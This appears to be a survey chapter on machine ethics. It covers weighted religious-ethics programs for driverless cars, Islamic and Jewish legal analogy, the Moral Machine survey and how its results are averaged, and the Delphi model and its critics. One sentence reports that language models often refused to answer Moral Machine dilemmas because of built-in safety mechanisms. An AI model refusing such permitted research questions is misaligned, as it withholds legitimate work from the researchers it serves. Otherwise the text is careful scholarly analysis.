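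Quran 5:32, the text cited for the Islamic axis, is a poor basis for counting lives. It compares saving one life to saving all mankind, which could be read to mean that one life already has the highest possible value, so five lives do not have five times as much. The verse also condemns killing, except of people who have committed murder or spread corruption in the land. A jurist would therefore want to know what the five criminals had done, but the program records only that they are criminals.

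Removing the head count from the sanctity of life saves the child in only some of the programs. With that term set to zero, the child wins 2.8 to −0.725 in the Islamic program but loses 0.4 to 3.354 in the Christian one. The child loses there because the program also multiplies "protect the vulnerable" by the number of people, and the five criminals are old enough to count as vulnerable. In the East Asian program, respect for elders adds more to the criminals' lead than reverence for life does.

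A stricter view of crime would reverse the Christian program's choice only if it raised the penalty per criminal from 0.8 to about 3.8, because the criminals lead by 14.954 points, or about 3 points each. That penalty would be larger than the 3.0 points the formula adds for being alive. In the Islamic program, the penalty would have to rise from 2.0 to about 4.1, which is also more than the weight of a life.

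The programs differ slightly in how many elderly criminals it takes to outweigh the child. The Christian and East Asian programs require two, while the Islamic program requires three, mostly because it has a higher penalty for crime and a bonus for compassion towards children. Nobody has shown that Muslims and Christians themselves have these thresholds.

Lahoz-Beltra suggests that a builder who wants a stricter ban on intentional harm can increase its weight. In this dilemma, however, raising the Christian weight from 2.5 to 250 would take the same number of points from both options, so the car would still save the five.

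### Results that do not match the formulas

The programs were also tested on simpler dilemmas, and some of the reported results are hard to reproduce. In the Christian program, a child scores 13.5 against three adults but 8.4 against an elderly person. A score should depend only on the people an option saves, and the printed formula gives 8.4 in both cases. The three adults score 16.1, which is higher than either figure, so the error does not change the choice.

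The East Asian results are more puzzling because one of them doesn't match the printed weights. Lahoz-Beltra reports that the program slightly favours one child over three adults, and explains this as a Buddhist and Confucian balance between compassion and collective well-being. With the printed weights, the child scores 9.0 and the adults 13.75. The child would score higher only if the program applied the penalty for intentional harm to the adults' side alone, which would reduce their score to 7.75.

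The same program reportedly prefers a child to an elderly person, out of respect for the young as the future of the family. The printed formula again gives the opposite result, by 9.25 to 9.0, unless the penalty is applied to one side only. The preference may therefore come from an accident in the code rather than from the religious value said to explain it. In the dilemma with the five criminals, Lahoz-Beltra applied the penalty to both options to avoid favouring the child.

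### Five hundred vehicles for each culture

In another experiment, Lahoz-Beltra compared cultures instead of religions. He took the idea from the Moral Machine, a mass online survey about whom a driverless car should spare, but he simulated vehicles instead of surveying people. For each of three cultures, "Western", "Eastern" and "Latin", 500 vehicles had to decide whether to swerve.

These vehicles have three weights. One is for lives saved, one for following moral rules, and one for preferences about age or social role. The program draws each vehicle's weights at random from around an average that Lahoz-Beltra set for its culture. It multiplies the weights by the values of the situation, adds the results to get a number *z*, and converts *z* into a probability of swerving:

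*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

In the first situation, swerving saves two lives but breaks a moral rule, so lives count as 2, rules as −1 and preferences as 0. For an average Western vehicle, *z* is 2 × 1.3 − 0.8 = 1.8, which gives a probability of about 86 per cent. The averages alone predict the reported results almost exactly:

| Culture | Weight for lives | Weight for rules | Weight for preferences | Predicted swerving | Reported swerving |
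|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 86% | 87% |
| Eastern | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 62% | 63% |
| Latin | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 73% | 72% |

Lahoz-Beltra then ran a chi-square test, which estimates how likely such large differences would be if the groups were really the same, and found a significant cultural difference (*p* < 0.05). But he had given the groups different weights, so the test only confirms that 500 vehicles per group are enough to detect a difference he had built in. The result would have been just as significant if he had swapped the labels "Western" and "Eastern".

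To learn about cultures from such a simulation, a builder would have to estimate the weights from people's answers and then test the program on answers that were not used in the estimate.

### The author's caveats

Lahoz-Beltra calls his numbers an approximation made for computing, and warns that a numerical "sanctity of life" has a precision that theological reasoning lacks. He admits that the Christian program merges Catholic, Orthodox, Protestant and Evangelical views, which might need different weights, and leaves those differences to future work. The East Asian program merges even more, since Confucians, Buddhists and Taoists disagree about matters as basic as whether family duties come first.

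Separate weights for each denomination would help with the merging, but not with teachings that forbid an act outright. The Christian axis for intentional harm cites Paul's rejection of doing evil so that good may come, which many theologians read as a ban that no benefit can override. The program only deducts five points for such harm, and a large enough group of people can always outweigh that. Moral pluralists would add that some values can't be measured on a common scale.

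Lahoz-Beltra argues that a machine with Christian ethics does more than calculate a score, because it includes respect for human beings. But he also writes that the programs maximise a utility function and do not follow rule-based constraints, so nothing in the code stops a car from choosing the option with the higher score.

Weights still have practical advantages. A weighted program will always give an answer in time, even when a car's brakes are failing and there is no time to consult a religious authority. Its reasoning is also easy to check, because anyone can redo the arithmetic to see why it decided against the child.

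### A teaching revised in 2018

None of the weights has a date, although their sources can change. Lahoz-Beltra's sources for the Christian "sanctity of life" include paragraphs 2258–2317 of the Catechism of the Catholic Church, the official summary of Catholic teaching. The Church has changed one of these paragraphs, 2267, which covers the death penalty.

The definitive Latin text of the Catechism appeared on 9 September 1997. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Catholic Church Expresses Strong Opposition to Capital Punishment in Catechism*, it did not exclude execution when this was the only practical way to defend people against an unjust aggressor, but it said such cases were now very rare, if they existed at all. In May 2018 Pope Francis approved a new text, which the Vatican published that August in the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith's *New revision of number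 2267 of the Catechism of the Catholic Church* (2018). The new text calls the death penalty "inadmissible" because a person keeps their dignity even after committing very serious crimes.

An accompanying document, the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith's *Letter to the Bishops regarding the new revision of number 2267* (2018), calls the change a development of doctrine that does not contradict earlier teaching. According to the letter, execution could be an acceptable way to protect the public when states could not easily stop a criminal from offending again, but modern prisons have removed that justification. Some Catholic scholars at the time considered the new text a reversal.

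A program with dated rules could represent the change by allowing execution as a last resort under the 1997 text and forbidding it under the 2018 text. The letter does not condemn everyone who carried out executions in the past, so if the programmer followed it, the new rule would resemble an abrogation. A jurist trained in naskh, the Islamic theory of replaced rulings, would also ask which text came later.

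The Christian program has only the number 3.0, so a user can't tell whether it reflects the older text or the newer one. The axis also cites *Evangelium vitae*, the 1995 encyclical and source of the 1997 text's teaching. Increasing the weight would not express the revision, because it would make every life count for more in every dilemma, while the new paragraph concerns what a state may do to someone it has convicted.

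The revision bears on how the program treats criminals, though it doesn't address whom a car should save and so doesn't prove any particular weight wrong. When the car must choose between a law-abiding adult and a criminal, the adult scores 6.0 and the criminal 3.7. A defender could point out that both receive the same 3.0 points for the sanctity of life. A critic could reply that the gap still makes a person's claim to rescue depend on a criminal record, which is hard to reconcile with a dignity that no crime removes.

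### Reasoning from earlier rulings

Islamic and Jewish jurists usually compare a new question with cases that earlier authorities have settled. A later mufti or rabbi can disagree with an earlier one, but has to explain why the new case is different or why the earlier reasoning fails. This differs from precedent in English law, where a higher court's decision binds lower courts.

In Islamic law the main form of this comparison is qiyas, or analogy. The jurist looks for the cause of an existing ruling, called the 'illa, and extends the ruling to new cases that share it. For example, in one report the Prophet says that people who exchange gold, silver, wheat, barley, dates or salt for the same good must exchange equal amounts, because any excess is riba. The report does not mention iron. Hanafi jurists usually think the rule applies to these goods because people sell them by weight or volume,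 so they extend it to iron. Shafi'i jurists don't extend it to iron, because they think the cause is that the goods are food or money.

Jewish jurists face similar choices. Many rabbis forbade switching on a light bulb on the Sabbath because its glowing filament resembles a fire. An LED has no such filament, so a rabbi who wants to forbid switching one on needs another reason, such as the argument by the Hazon Ish, a twentieth-century authority, that completing a circuit is a kind of building.

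This is why a single book is a poor basis for a program. *FaithfulBench* (2026), a test of whether chatbots' advice fits the faith a user professes, takes its Jewish standard from an eighteenth-century guide to ethics rather than from the Shulhan Arukh, the best-known code of Jewish law. The paper explains that no legal text could give accurate verdicts without its commentaries and the responsa, the written answers of rabbis to particular questions. The test leaves genuine disputes to the user's own rabbi. Unlike weights, responsa also have authors, places and usually dates.

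For decades, software has helped jurists find earlier rulings. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported on an Israeli project, used mainly by lawyers, that had put the works of hundreds of rabbis on a computer. Some ultra-Orthodox rabbis did not want a computer to settle religious disputes, but the former chief rabbi Ovadia Yosef approved of the project when it added seven volumes of his own responsa. *A case based tool as intelligent assistance to mufti* describes a later program, El Bayane, intended to retrieve earlier cases that could help a mufti write a fatwa, or legal opinion, on a new situation. In both systems, a person still decides whether the old case is similar enough to the new one.

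Abdelwahab (2026), in *Computational Extraction of Legal Causes via al-Sabr wa al-Taqsim*, tries to automate the search for the cause of a ruling. In the classical method named in the title, a jurist lists the possible causes and eliminates them one by one. The journal is little known and accepted the paper twelve days after receiving it, but the basic procedure is simple enough to check by hand.

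One of his examples is tayammum, in which a Muslim uses clean dust instead of water to purify himself before prayer. Abdelwahab reduces the question to five yes-or-no items: whether the person is ritually impure, whether the time for prayer has begun, whether clean dust is available, whether water is available, and whether the person has a valid excuse. There are 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and a jurist must supply the ruling for each. The algorithm then works in three steps:

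1. It finds every combination of items that always leads to the same ruling.
2. It removes any item that makes no difference. Two rules permitting dust remain. Both require impurity, prayer time and dust, and one adds a lack of water while the other adds an excuse.
3. It treats the items that both rules share as conditions, and the remaining items (no water, or an excuse) as candidate causes.

Unlike a list of weights, this table can express a strict requirement. For example, if the time for prayer has not begun, no excuse can make up for it. The table is specific to one school and one reference text, so another school can have its own table, and a reader can compare them to see where the schools disagree. The table doesn't record when a ruling changed, but a builder could make a separate one for each period.

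However, the algorithm finds a pattern in answers that a jurist has already given; it does not perform analogy. If a traveller has only enough water to drink, for example, someone must compare the case with earlier ones and decide whether thirst is a valid excuse before the program can look up the answer. Abdelwahab accepts that jurists must judge whether a candidate is the real cause, and states that the builder has to reconstruct the model if a case requires a concept outside the table.

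Language models can attempt the comparison themselves. In Canopy Forum's *AI and Jewish Law*, the law professor Michael Broyde describes uploading rabbinic sources to ChatGPT 4.0, now an old model, and asking it a new question of Jewish law. The model constructed both an argument and a counterargument. He could not tell whether skills that a model learns from other legal systems carry over to rabbinic reasoning.

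*IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test that covers Islamic law. It gave nine language models 718 tasks based on 38 legal texts from seven schools. Some tasks required the models to identify the cause of a ruling or draw an analogy to a new case. The best model answered 67.65 per cent of all tasks correctly and invented material in 21.25 per cent.

The models did better on complex reasoning than on moderately difficult tasks that required exact knowledge, such as listing the conditions of a contract. Elmahjub and colleagues think the models rely on general associations and long explanations, which make them look competent even when they lack precise knowledge of the texts. They therefore do not take the result as evidence of sound legal reasoning. An analogy from a misstated ruling can be logical at every step and still give a Muslim the wrong answer about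 what her school of law permits.

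## Country differences from a mass survey: the Moral Machine experiment

Lahoz-Beltra chose the weights of his "Western", "Eastern" and "Latin" cars himself, whereas the Moral Machine, the online survey that gave him the idea, was used to estimate such numbers from people's answers. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions made by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories between June 2016 and December 2017.

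### The dilemmas

In each dilemma, a driverless car has to kill one of two groups, and visitors to the website click on the outcome they prefer. In one, the car's brakes have failed. If it stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills its passengers, who are a man, a woman and a boy.

A session has 13 dilemmas. One is completely random, and the other 12 cover six contrasts: men or women, young or old, fit or overweight, high or low social status, humans or pets, and more or fewer lives. The website also randomly varies which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

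Because everything else varies at random, Awad and colleagues could estimate the effect of each attribute separately. For age, they calculated:

effect = P(visitors spare the young) − P(visitors spare the elderly)

The effect of age was 0.49. Because visitors had to spare one side, this means they spared the young about three times out of four. An effect of zero would mean either that visitors ignored age or that opposite preferences cancelled out.

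The strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the elderly. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* lists the weaker preferences, in descending order, as those for sparing people who obey the law, people of high status, fit people, women, and pedestrians, and for keeping the car on course.

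Almost half a million visitors also answered questions about themselves. Awad and colleagues compared their preferences by age, gender, education, income, politics and religiosity, and found none that reversed between groups. For example, both men and women preferred to spare women, but the preference was weaker among men.

### Three clusters of countries

The website located visitors by their internet address. For each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, Awad and colleagues calculated the nine effects and put them on a common scale. An algorithm then repeatedly merged the most similar countries or groups of countries, which produced three large clusters:

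| Cluster | Examples | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America, many European countries | Between the other two on age and status |
| Eastern | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia | Much weaker preference for the young and for high status |
| Southern | Latin America, France and some territories once under French rule | Much stronger preference for the young and for high status; strong preference for women and fit people; weaker preference for humans over pets |

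All three clusters had a similar weak preference for pedestrians over passengers and a similar moderate preference for people who cross legally.

The clusters differ mostly in degree. On the published plots, countries' figures for sparing the young range from roughly 0.4 to 0.6. Visitors from a country at the bottom of that range spare the young about 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent at the top. The common scale makes such gaps look larger because it stretches every attribute to the same spread, no matter how little countries disagree about it.

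Some of the differences correlate with countries' economies, institutions and cultures, though Awad and colleagues don't claim to know the causes. Visitors from countries with high economic inequality had a stronger preference for sparing people of high status, and visitors from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers. People from individualistic cultures had a stronger preference for saving more lives, and those from collectivistic cultures had a weaker preference for sparing the young.

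### Turning answers into an algorithm

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used about 18 million of the website's comparisons, from 1.3 million voters, to build a program that could choose for a car. It works in four steps:

1. **Collect comparisons.** Each option is a list of 23 numbers, *x*. They include counts of 20 types of character, such as "female doctor" or "dog", and show whether the victims are passengers and whether they are crossing legally.
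2. **Learn a model of each voter.** The program finds the list of weights, *β*, that best explains the voter's choices. It assumes that the voter prefers *x* to *z* with probability Φ(*β*·*x* − *β*·*z*), where *β*·*x* is the weighted total for option *x*, and Φ is a standard curve that converts any number into a probability.
3. **Average the models.** The program adds up everyone's weights and divides by the number of voters.
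4. **Choose.** In a crash, the car scores each option with the average weights and takes the one with the highest score.

The program averages the models in advance because a car couldn't evaluate 1.3 million of them in time. Noothigattu and colleagues would use the program only as a last resort, when the car can't avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't resolve it.

To test the averaging, they estimated which option would win a vote among the models of individual voters. The averaged model chose the same option in 98.2 per cent of cases with two options, and in 95.1 per cent with ten. This shows that averaging changes few results, but not that the individual models are accurate. Voters had made only about 14 comparisons each. In a simulation with artificial voters, the program found the right winner 84.3 per cent of the time with 30 comparisons per voter, and 92.4 per cent of the time with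 100.

### How pooling can hide a country

Suppose a car can save either one child or two elderly people. Voters in countries A and B all give one point for each life, plus a bonus for a child that differs between the two countries. Country A has 70 per cent of the voters.

| Model | Points per life | Bonus for a child | Score for the child | Score for the elderly pair | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
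| Country A | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 2.0 | Child |
| Country B | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 2.0 | Elderly pair |
| Pooled | 1.0 | 1.24 | 2.24 | 2.0 | Child |

The pooled bonus is 0.7 × 1.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 1.24. A car using the pooled model saves the child even in country B, where voters wanted the opposite. An engineer who sees only this number can't tell whether everyone cares moderately about children or the two countries disagree.

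The result also depends on who visited the website. If 70 per cent of the voters had come from B, the bonus would be 0.76 and the car would save the elderly pair in both countries. Awad and colleagues compared 130 countries, with between 101 and 448,125 respondents each. An average over individuals gives the largest sample more than 4,000 times the weight of the smallest.

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, show that averaging weights can give a minority less than its share of influence, and that the shortfall grows as the groups disagree more. They model two groups, each with uniform preferences, and calculate how often the minority gets its way when the groups disagree. If the groups agree on half of all possible choices, their model implies that a minority of 30 per cent wins about 26 per cent of the disputes. If the groups agree on only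 one choice in six, it wins about 12.5 per cent.

Voters may also misreport their preferences to pull the average their way. Feffer and colleagues find that the majority can always cancel out the minority's influence by doing this. Letting a randomly chosen voter decide each case would remove the incentive to misreport, but they note that this has serious drawbacks.

A builder could keep several models instead of one. Noothigattu and colleagues mention this option, but to improve accuracy rather than to protect minorities. A car could then load the model for whichever country it is in, but crossing a border would change whom it saves. *The Relativistic Car* explains that a metaethical relativist can accept both countries' models, while a universalist has to say that one of the two societies is mistaken.

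### Who answered, and when

The respondents chose to take part. Most of those who gave their details were men, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match the US population by gender, age, income and education. The direction and order of the effects stayed the same, except for the weak preference between pedestrians and passengers. This is reassuring about the American results, but reweighting can't correct for unmeasured traits, such as an interest in driverless cars. In countries where few people are online, the site's visitors may be even less typical of the population.

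The answers are also about nine years old. *Goodness behind a wheel* notes that driverless cars already operate in some American cities. People who have ridden in one, or have read about a fatal crash, may answer differently from people who had only imagined such cars in 2016. The survey can't show such a change because it covers only 18 months.

The website also told visitors exactly who would die, which a real car would rarely know. Awad and colleagues call this technologically unrealistic but necessary to keep the project manageable. According to the survey article *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, people in another study wanted the car to stay in its lane and brake by default, whether or not this produced the best outcome.

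### Country as a stand-in for culture

The Moral Machine experiment assigned visitors to countries by internet address, which shows where someone is but not which community's norms they accept. This method counts a Filipino nurse in Saudi Arabia as Saudi and combines Nigeria's Muslims and Christians into one set of results. Awad and colleagues asked visitors about religion, but their published comparison is between more and less religious people, not between religious traditions.

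There is some evidence that the country differences reflect culture. The clusters of countries broadly match an existing map of cultural values, and they reappeared among visitors who had used only the pictures, so language probably doesn't explain them. In a comparison of 72 countries, people in those culturally closer to the United States tended to answer more like Americans. The correlation was 0.49, which is substantial but leaves much of the variation unexplained.

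The clusters are much broader than what a believer would call a tradition. The Eastern cluster includes both Japan and Pakistan, although a Japanese Buddhist and a Pakistani Muslim may have quite different reasons for giving the same answer.

Even a real difference between countries may have little to do with deep cultural values. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, a survey in Britain and Japan, found that the preference for protecting pedestrians was much stronger in Japan. It suggests communitarian values as an explanation, but also lower car ownership and recent news about accidents involving elderly drivers. Awad and colleagues had found this preference about equally weak in all three clusters, so a cluster's average may hide a country that differs from the others in it.

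*Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* reports seven studies designed to replicate the experiment, with more than 12,000 decisions from people in the United States and Denmark. Both countries are in the Western cluster, so these studies cannot test differences between clusters.

### The missing option to treat people equally

The Moral Machine did not let visitors say that a car should ignore age or gender. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether this mattered. They recruited about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, in samples that roughly matched each country's population, and randomly gave some of them the extra option of treating both groups equally. They analysed answers from 2,352 people after exclusions, which were mostly for failed attention checks.

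Of the people who had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7 per cent chose women, but 97.9 per cent of those who were offered equal treatment as an option selected it. About 80 per cent wanted the car to treat children and elderly people equally. Equal treatment was the most popular answer to every question except the one about the number of lives.

In a published reply, Awad and colleagues objected to the wording of the options. The first two contained the word "kill" but the third did not, and they argued that the third would have been less attractive if it had been worded "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had tried a more neutral wording in a second study. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, but 92.6 per cent still wanted the car to ignore gender.

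Awad and colleagues also published new data from their website, where 585,531 visitors had used sliders to state how much each attribute should matter. Leaving a slider in the middle meant equal treatment. Visitors still favoured humans, larger groups, the young and people who cross legally. The most common answer was equal treatment for gender, fitness and social status, although the same visitors had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas.

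The slider data are not conclusive, because the website set each slider's starting position from the visitor's earlier choices, which may have influenced the visitor's final answer. Still, both methods suggest that people do not want cars to act on some of the preferences that forced choices reveal. The public's view on age is unclear because the two methods produced different results.

### From a preference to a norm

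Awad and colleagues present their data as information for policymakers, who should know what the public thinks but need not follow it. They warn that their sample means the results should not be taken as the "final word" on what societies prefer. Elsewhere they go further and describe machine ethics as a chance to decide together what is right and make machines "unerringly follow these moral preferences".

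Awad and colleagues compare their results with rules that a German ethics commission on automated driving proposed in 2017. Rule 7 puts human life above animal life, as most visitors did. Rule 9 leaves open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many, but forbids any distinction by personal features such as age. This ban conflicts with the visitors' strong preference for sparing the young. Awad and colleagues conclude only that a government with such a rule must be ready to explain it when a car kills a child, not that Germany should change the rule.

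Even if most people wanted to spare the young, rule 9 could still be right, because a rule against discrimination exists partly to protect people from the preferences of others. Bigman and Gray ask what would happen if the website made people choose between black and white pedestrians. The totals might reveal a racial bias, but nobody would take that as a reason to build cars that discriminate by race.

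Choosing an outcome is also weak evidence of a norm, because a visitor may spare the athlete without thinking that someone who chose otherwise deserves blame. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* reused the answers of 51,122 visitors to see how closely those answers followed various ethical theories. It left out gender, fitness and social status because the theories do not distinguish between people on those grounds.

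### Language models on the same dilemmas

Researchers have since given the dilemmas to language models. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 models and variants on up to 10,000 dilemmas each and calculated the same nine effects. The paper measures how far each model is from the worldwide human figures:

*D* = √[(*m*₁ − *h*₁)² + … + (*m*₉ − *h*₉)²]

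Here each *m* is one of the model's effects and each *h* is the matching human effect. On average, *D* fell by about 21 per cent with each tenfold increase in a model's size, so halving it would take a model about a thousand times larger. Size accounted for only half of the variation. Models that reason at length before answering were closer to the human figures, especially when they were small. An earlier, smaller comparison, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024), included GPT-4 and Llama 2.

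A smaller distance doesn't mean better moral judgement. A model that ignored gender, fitness and status, as the German rule requires, would score worse than an otherwise identical model that favoured women, athletes and executives as much as the visitors did. The human figures are also a worldwide average from 2016 and 2017. Takemoto points out that most respondents were from Western countries, and that the results might differ if the models were compared with a particular cluster. A model could move closer to the average while moving away from the Eastern cluster, just as the pooled model above overruled country B.

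*Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) compares language models' choices with more than 100 million human votes on 27 trolley problems, some of them deliberately absurd. Because these dilemmas differ from the Moral Machine's, the results aren't a direct test of its findings.

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports that models often refused to answer Moral Machine dilemmas in initial tests because of their built-in safety mechanisms. Takemoto's analysis uses only answers that choose one side, so a model's refusal to choose between a man and a woman, for example, does not affect the result. Visitors who closed the Moral Machine website in 2016 without choosing likewise did not affect the survey's results.

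## One model of present-day judgement: Delphi and its critics

The Moral Machine covered only car crashes. In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI, a research organisation in Seattle, launched Delphi, a language model that predicted how people would judge almost any everyday act. A visitor to its website who typed "helping a friend" got the answer "it's good", and one who typed "helping a friend spread fake news" got "it's bad".

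### The Norm Bank

Delphi learned from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million moral judgements. As Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, they assembled it from four existing datasets:

| Dataset | Entries | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 1.5 million | Rules of thumb, such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" |
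| Moral Stories | 144,000 | Short stories with a moral and an immoral action |
| Social Bias Frames | 28,000 | Social media posts, marked for whether they are offensive |
| ETHICS | 21,000 | Short scenarios with a clear answer |

Many of the situations came from Reddit, a discussion website. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Word on Machine Ethics* that Social Chemistry and Moral Stories draw heavily on one Reddit forum, where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers whether they behaved badly. The judgements came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Where the original papers describe these workers, most were white, educated Americans.

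The collection contains far fewer than 1.7 million separate opinions, because Jiang and colleagues used a program to generate extra entries from existing ones. For example, they reversed "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" to get "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", and labelled the new statement as one to disagree with. They also turned statements into questions and combined acts with different circumstances.

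### Answers and accuracy

Delphi started as T5, a Google language model with 11 billion adjustable numbers. A group that included three of Delphi's builders trained T5 further on common-sense questions, and Jiang and colleagues then trained the resulting model on the Norm Bank. If the user describes an act, Delphi classes it as positive, negative or discretionary (a matter of personal choice) and adds a short phrase such as "it's rude". If the user makes a claim, such as "women cannot be scientists", Delphi agrees or disagrees and adds a phrase such as "no, women can".

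Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi was 92.8 per cent accurate. They tested it on 1,000 examples it had not seen in training and counted an answer as correct if at least two of three crowdworkers judged it plausible. This is an easier test than predicting the original worker's exact answer, since "it's rude" and "it's inappropriate" may both be plausible. It also measures agreement with people recruited through the same website, not moral correctness.

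On the same test, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 60.2 per cent without examples of the task and 82.8 per cent with some. The later GPT-4 scored 79.5 per cent without examples. Jiang and colleagues conclude that general training does not fully teach a model to predict moral judgements. But GPT-3's gain of more than 20 points suggests that much of the gap came from unfamiliarity with the task. Jiang and colleagues do not report a GPT-4 score with examples.

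### Sensitivity to circumstances

Small changes in wording can reverse a moral judgement. Delphi classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. It judged mowing the lawn late at night negatively, but not if the owner lived in the middle of nowhere.

To test this more systematically, Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations with added circumstances. Delphi's judgement always moved in the same direction as people's. When the researchers also required the size of the change to match, agreement fell to 74.5 per cent.

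Visitors soon found weaknesses. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi accepted spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children and objected only at $15 billion. Other visitors got racist and sexist answers, or approval of genocide. Within days the website carried a disclaimer, and visitors later had to accept terms before asking anything. Delphi's builders also admitted that it had trouble with illegal acts. In a passage quoted in Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, they write that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light.

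### Cultural and social bias

Delphi's judgements matched some foreign customs. It classified greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam. But it also classified eating with the left hand as normal in India and Sri Lanka, where many people find it unclean and offensive. Jiang and colleagues conclude that Delphi mainly reflects the moral expectations of part of the US population in the twenty-first century.

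Delphi's developers used the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to test the model for social bias. They combined 38 rights with 213 groups of people to produce 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted any disagreement as a sign of bias. Delphi disagreed with 1.3 per cent of the statements overall, but with about 6 per cent of those that mentioned wealth or class.

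Adding "should", as in "poor people should have the right to own property", reduced the rate to 0.2 per cent. Some of the original errors may therefore reflect how poor people are treated, not how the crowdworkers thought they should be treated. A model trained on short phrases can easily confuse the two.

### The case against averaging

Talat and colleagues responded within weeks of Delphi's release and later published a revised version, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022). They object to the whole project of predicting moral judgements from text, and think it would still be flawed if the predictions were more accurate.

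They begin with the most that such a model could achieve. Let *s* be a situation and *j* a judgement of it. Training adjusts the model's probabilities, *p*(*j* | *s*), to make this sum as small as possible over all the examples:

−Σ log *p*(*jₙ* | *sₙ*)

The sum is smallest when the probabilities match how often people gave each judgement. If 60 per cent of workers call an act rude and 40 per cent call it fine, a perfect model gives those answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. So at best the model reproduces a poll of one population at one time. Delphi's users see less than such a poll would show, because Delphi prints a single answer whether people were split or nearly unanimous.

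A poll does not show what is right. When visitors to a country fair guessed the weight of an ox, their average guess was very close, and anyone could check it by weighing the ox. Talat and colleagues argue that morality has no such measurement. In parts of Europe most people are prejudiced against Roma, and a model trained on their judgements could learn the same prejudice. Talat and colleagues consider discrimination against Roma wrong however many people support it.

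Moral judgements also change over time. People defended slavery in the nineteenth century, but most now reject it. Hostility to homosexuality was widely accepted in the twentieth century, and far fewer people accept it today. Talat and colleagues expect later generations to look back on some of our views in the same way. They also doubt that one population's judgements will transfer readily to another.

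Abolitionists and gay rights campaigners changed accepted moral views by disagreeing openly, giving reasons and persuading others. Talat and colleagues infer that a society needs a "right to contestation", meaning that people must be able to challenge norms publicly. To do so, they need to know which norm is being applied. Delphi's verdict "it's wrong" comes without a reason, and the user cannot argue with it. Talat and colleagues call a system that turns existing opinion into verdicts "populism without democracy", because it appeals to the majority but gives nobody a chance to take part.

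The critics add that nobody is accountable for Delphi's verdicts. A crowdworker can defend a judgement she made about a quarrel between flatmates, but she neither knows nor controls what Delphi does with it. If a company built such a model into another product, a customer might not find out that a moral prediction had affected a decision. European data protection law gives people a right to challenge some automated decisions, but this right would be hard to use against a prediction hidden inside a larger system.

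The argument is strongest for a hidden or binding verdict. An opinion poll also produces a single result, and people go on arguing after they read it. Visitors to Delphi's website contested its answers in newspapers and on social media, but only its builders could decide whether to change anything. Later sections take up the larger question of whether moral machines would slow moral progress more generally.

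### The builders' replies

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, a revised version of the original paper, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) answer that Delphi describes moral judgements rather than prescribing them. They trace the method to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 collecting many people's judgements of particular cases and looking for the principles behind them. They also argue that scientists who wrote the principles themselves would be imposing their own values.

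Talat and colleagues reject the distinction between describing moral judgements and making them, because to call an act wrong is to say that people ought not to do it. This goes too far as a general rule. A historian can report that a town considered dancing sinful without condemning dancers. But the historian attributes the view to the town, and Delphi's answers include no such attribution. An answer such as "Most of the American crowdworkers we asked would call this wrong" would be a description.

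The builders also weaken their defence by using Delphi's predictions as a standard of conduct. Jiang and colleagues had Delphi choose the most morally positive sentences for computer-written stories, and some of them worked on a separate project that used it to steer game-playing programs away from harmful acts.

The two sides are closer on averages than they seem. Jiang and colleagues accept that crowds share prejudices, and cite Rawls's later view that principles of justice must also correct popular judgements. The journal version describes two attempts to make such corrections.

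For the first, called Delphi+, the builders selected 78,131 queries from the public website, many of them about race, gender or other identities. At least three crowdworkers checked Delphi's answer to each query and corrected it if necessary. Adding these corrections to the training data reduced the share of human rights statements that the model disagreed with from 1.3 to 0.7 per cent. This shows that builders can update such a model, but the public supplied only the questions. The builders chose which ones to use and paid other people to check the answers.

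The second attempt combines Delphi with written rules, based on ten principles that the philosopher Bernard Gert considered common to most thoughtful people. Suppose a user enters "mass genocide for greater good", a query that Delphi got wrong:

1. The program rewords the query and splits it into parts, such as "mass genocide" and "achieve a greater good".
2. It collects Delphi's judgement of each version and part, along with the results of rules such as "do not kill".
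3. It marks the pairs of judgements that contradict each other, and looks for the best compromise between keeping judgements and removing contradictions.
4. The majority of the remaining judgements decides the answer, which here is negative.

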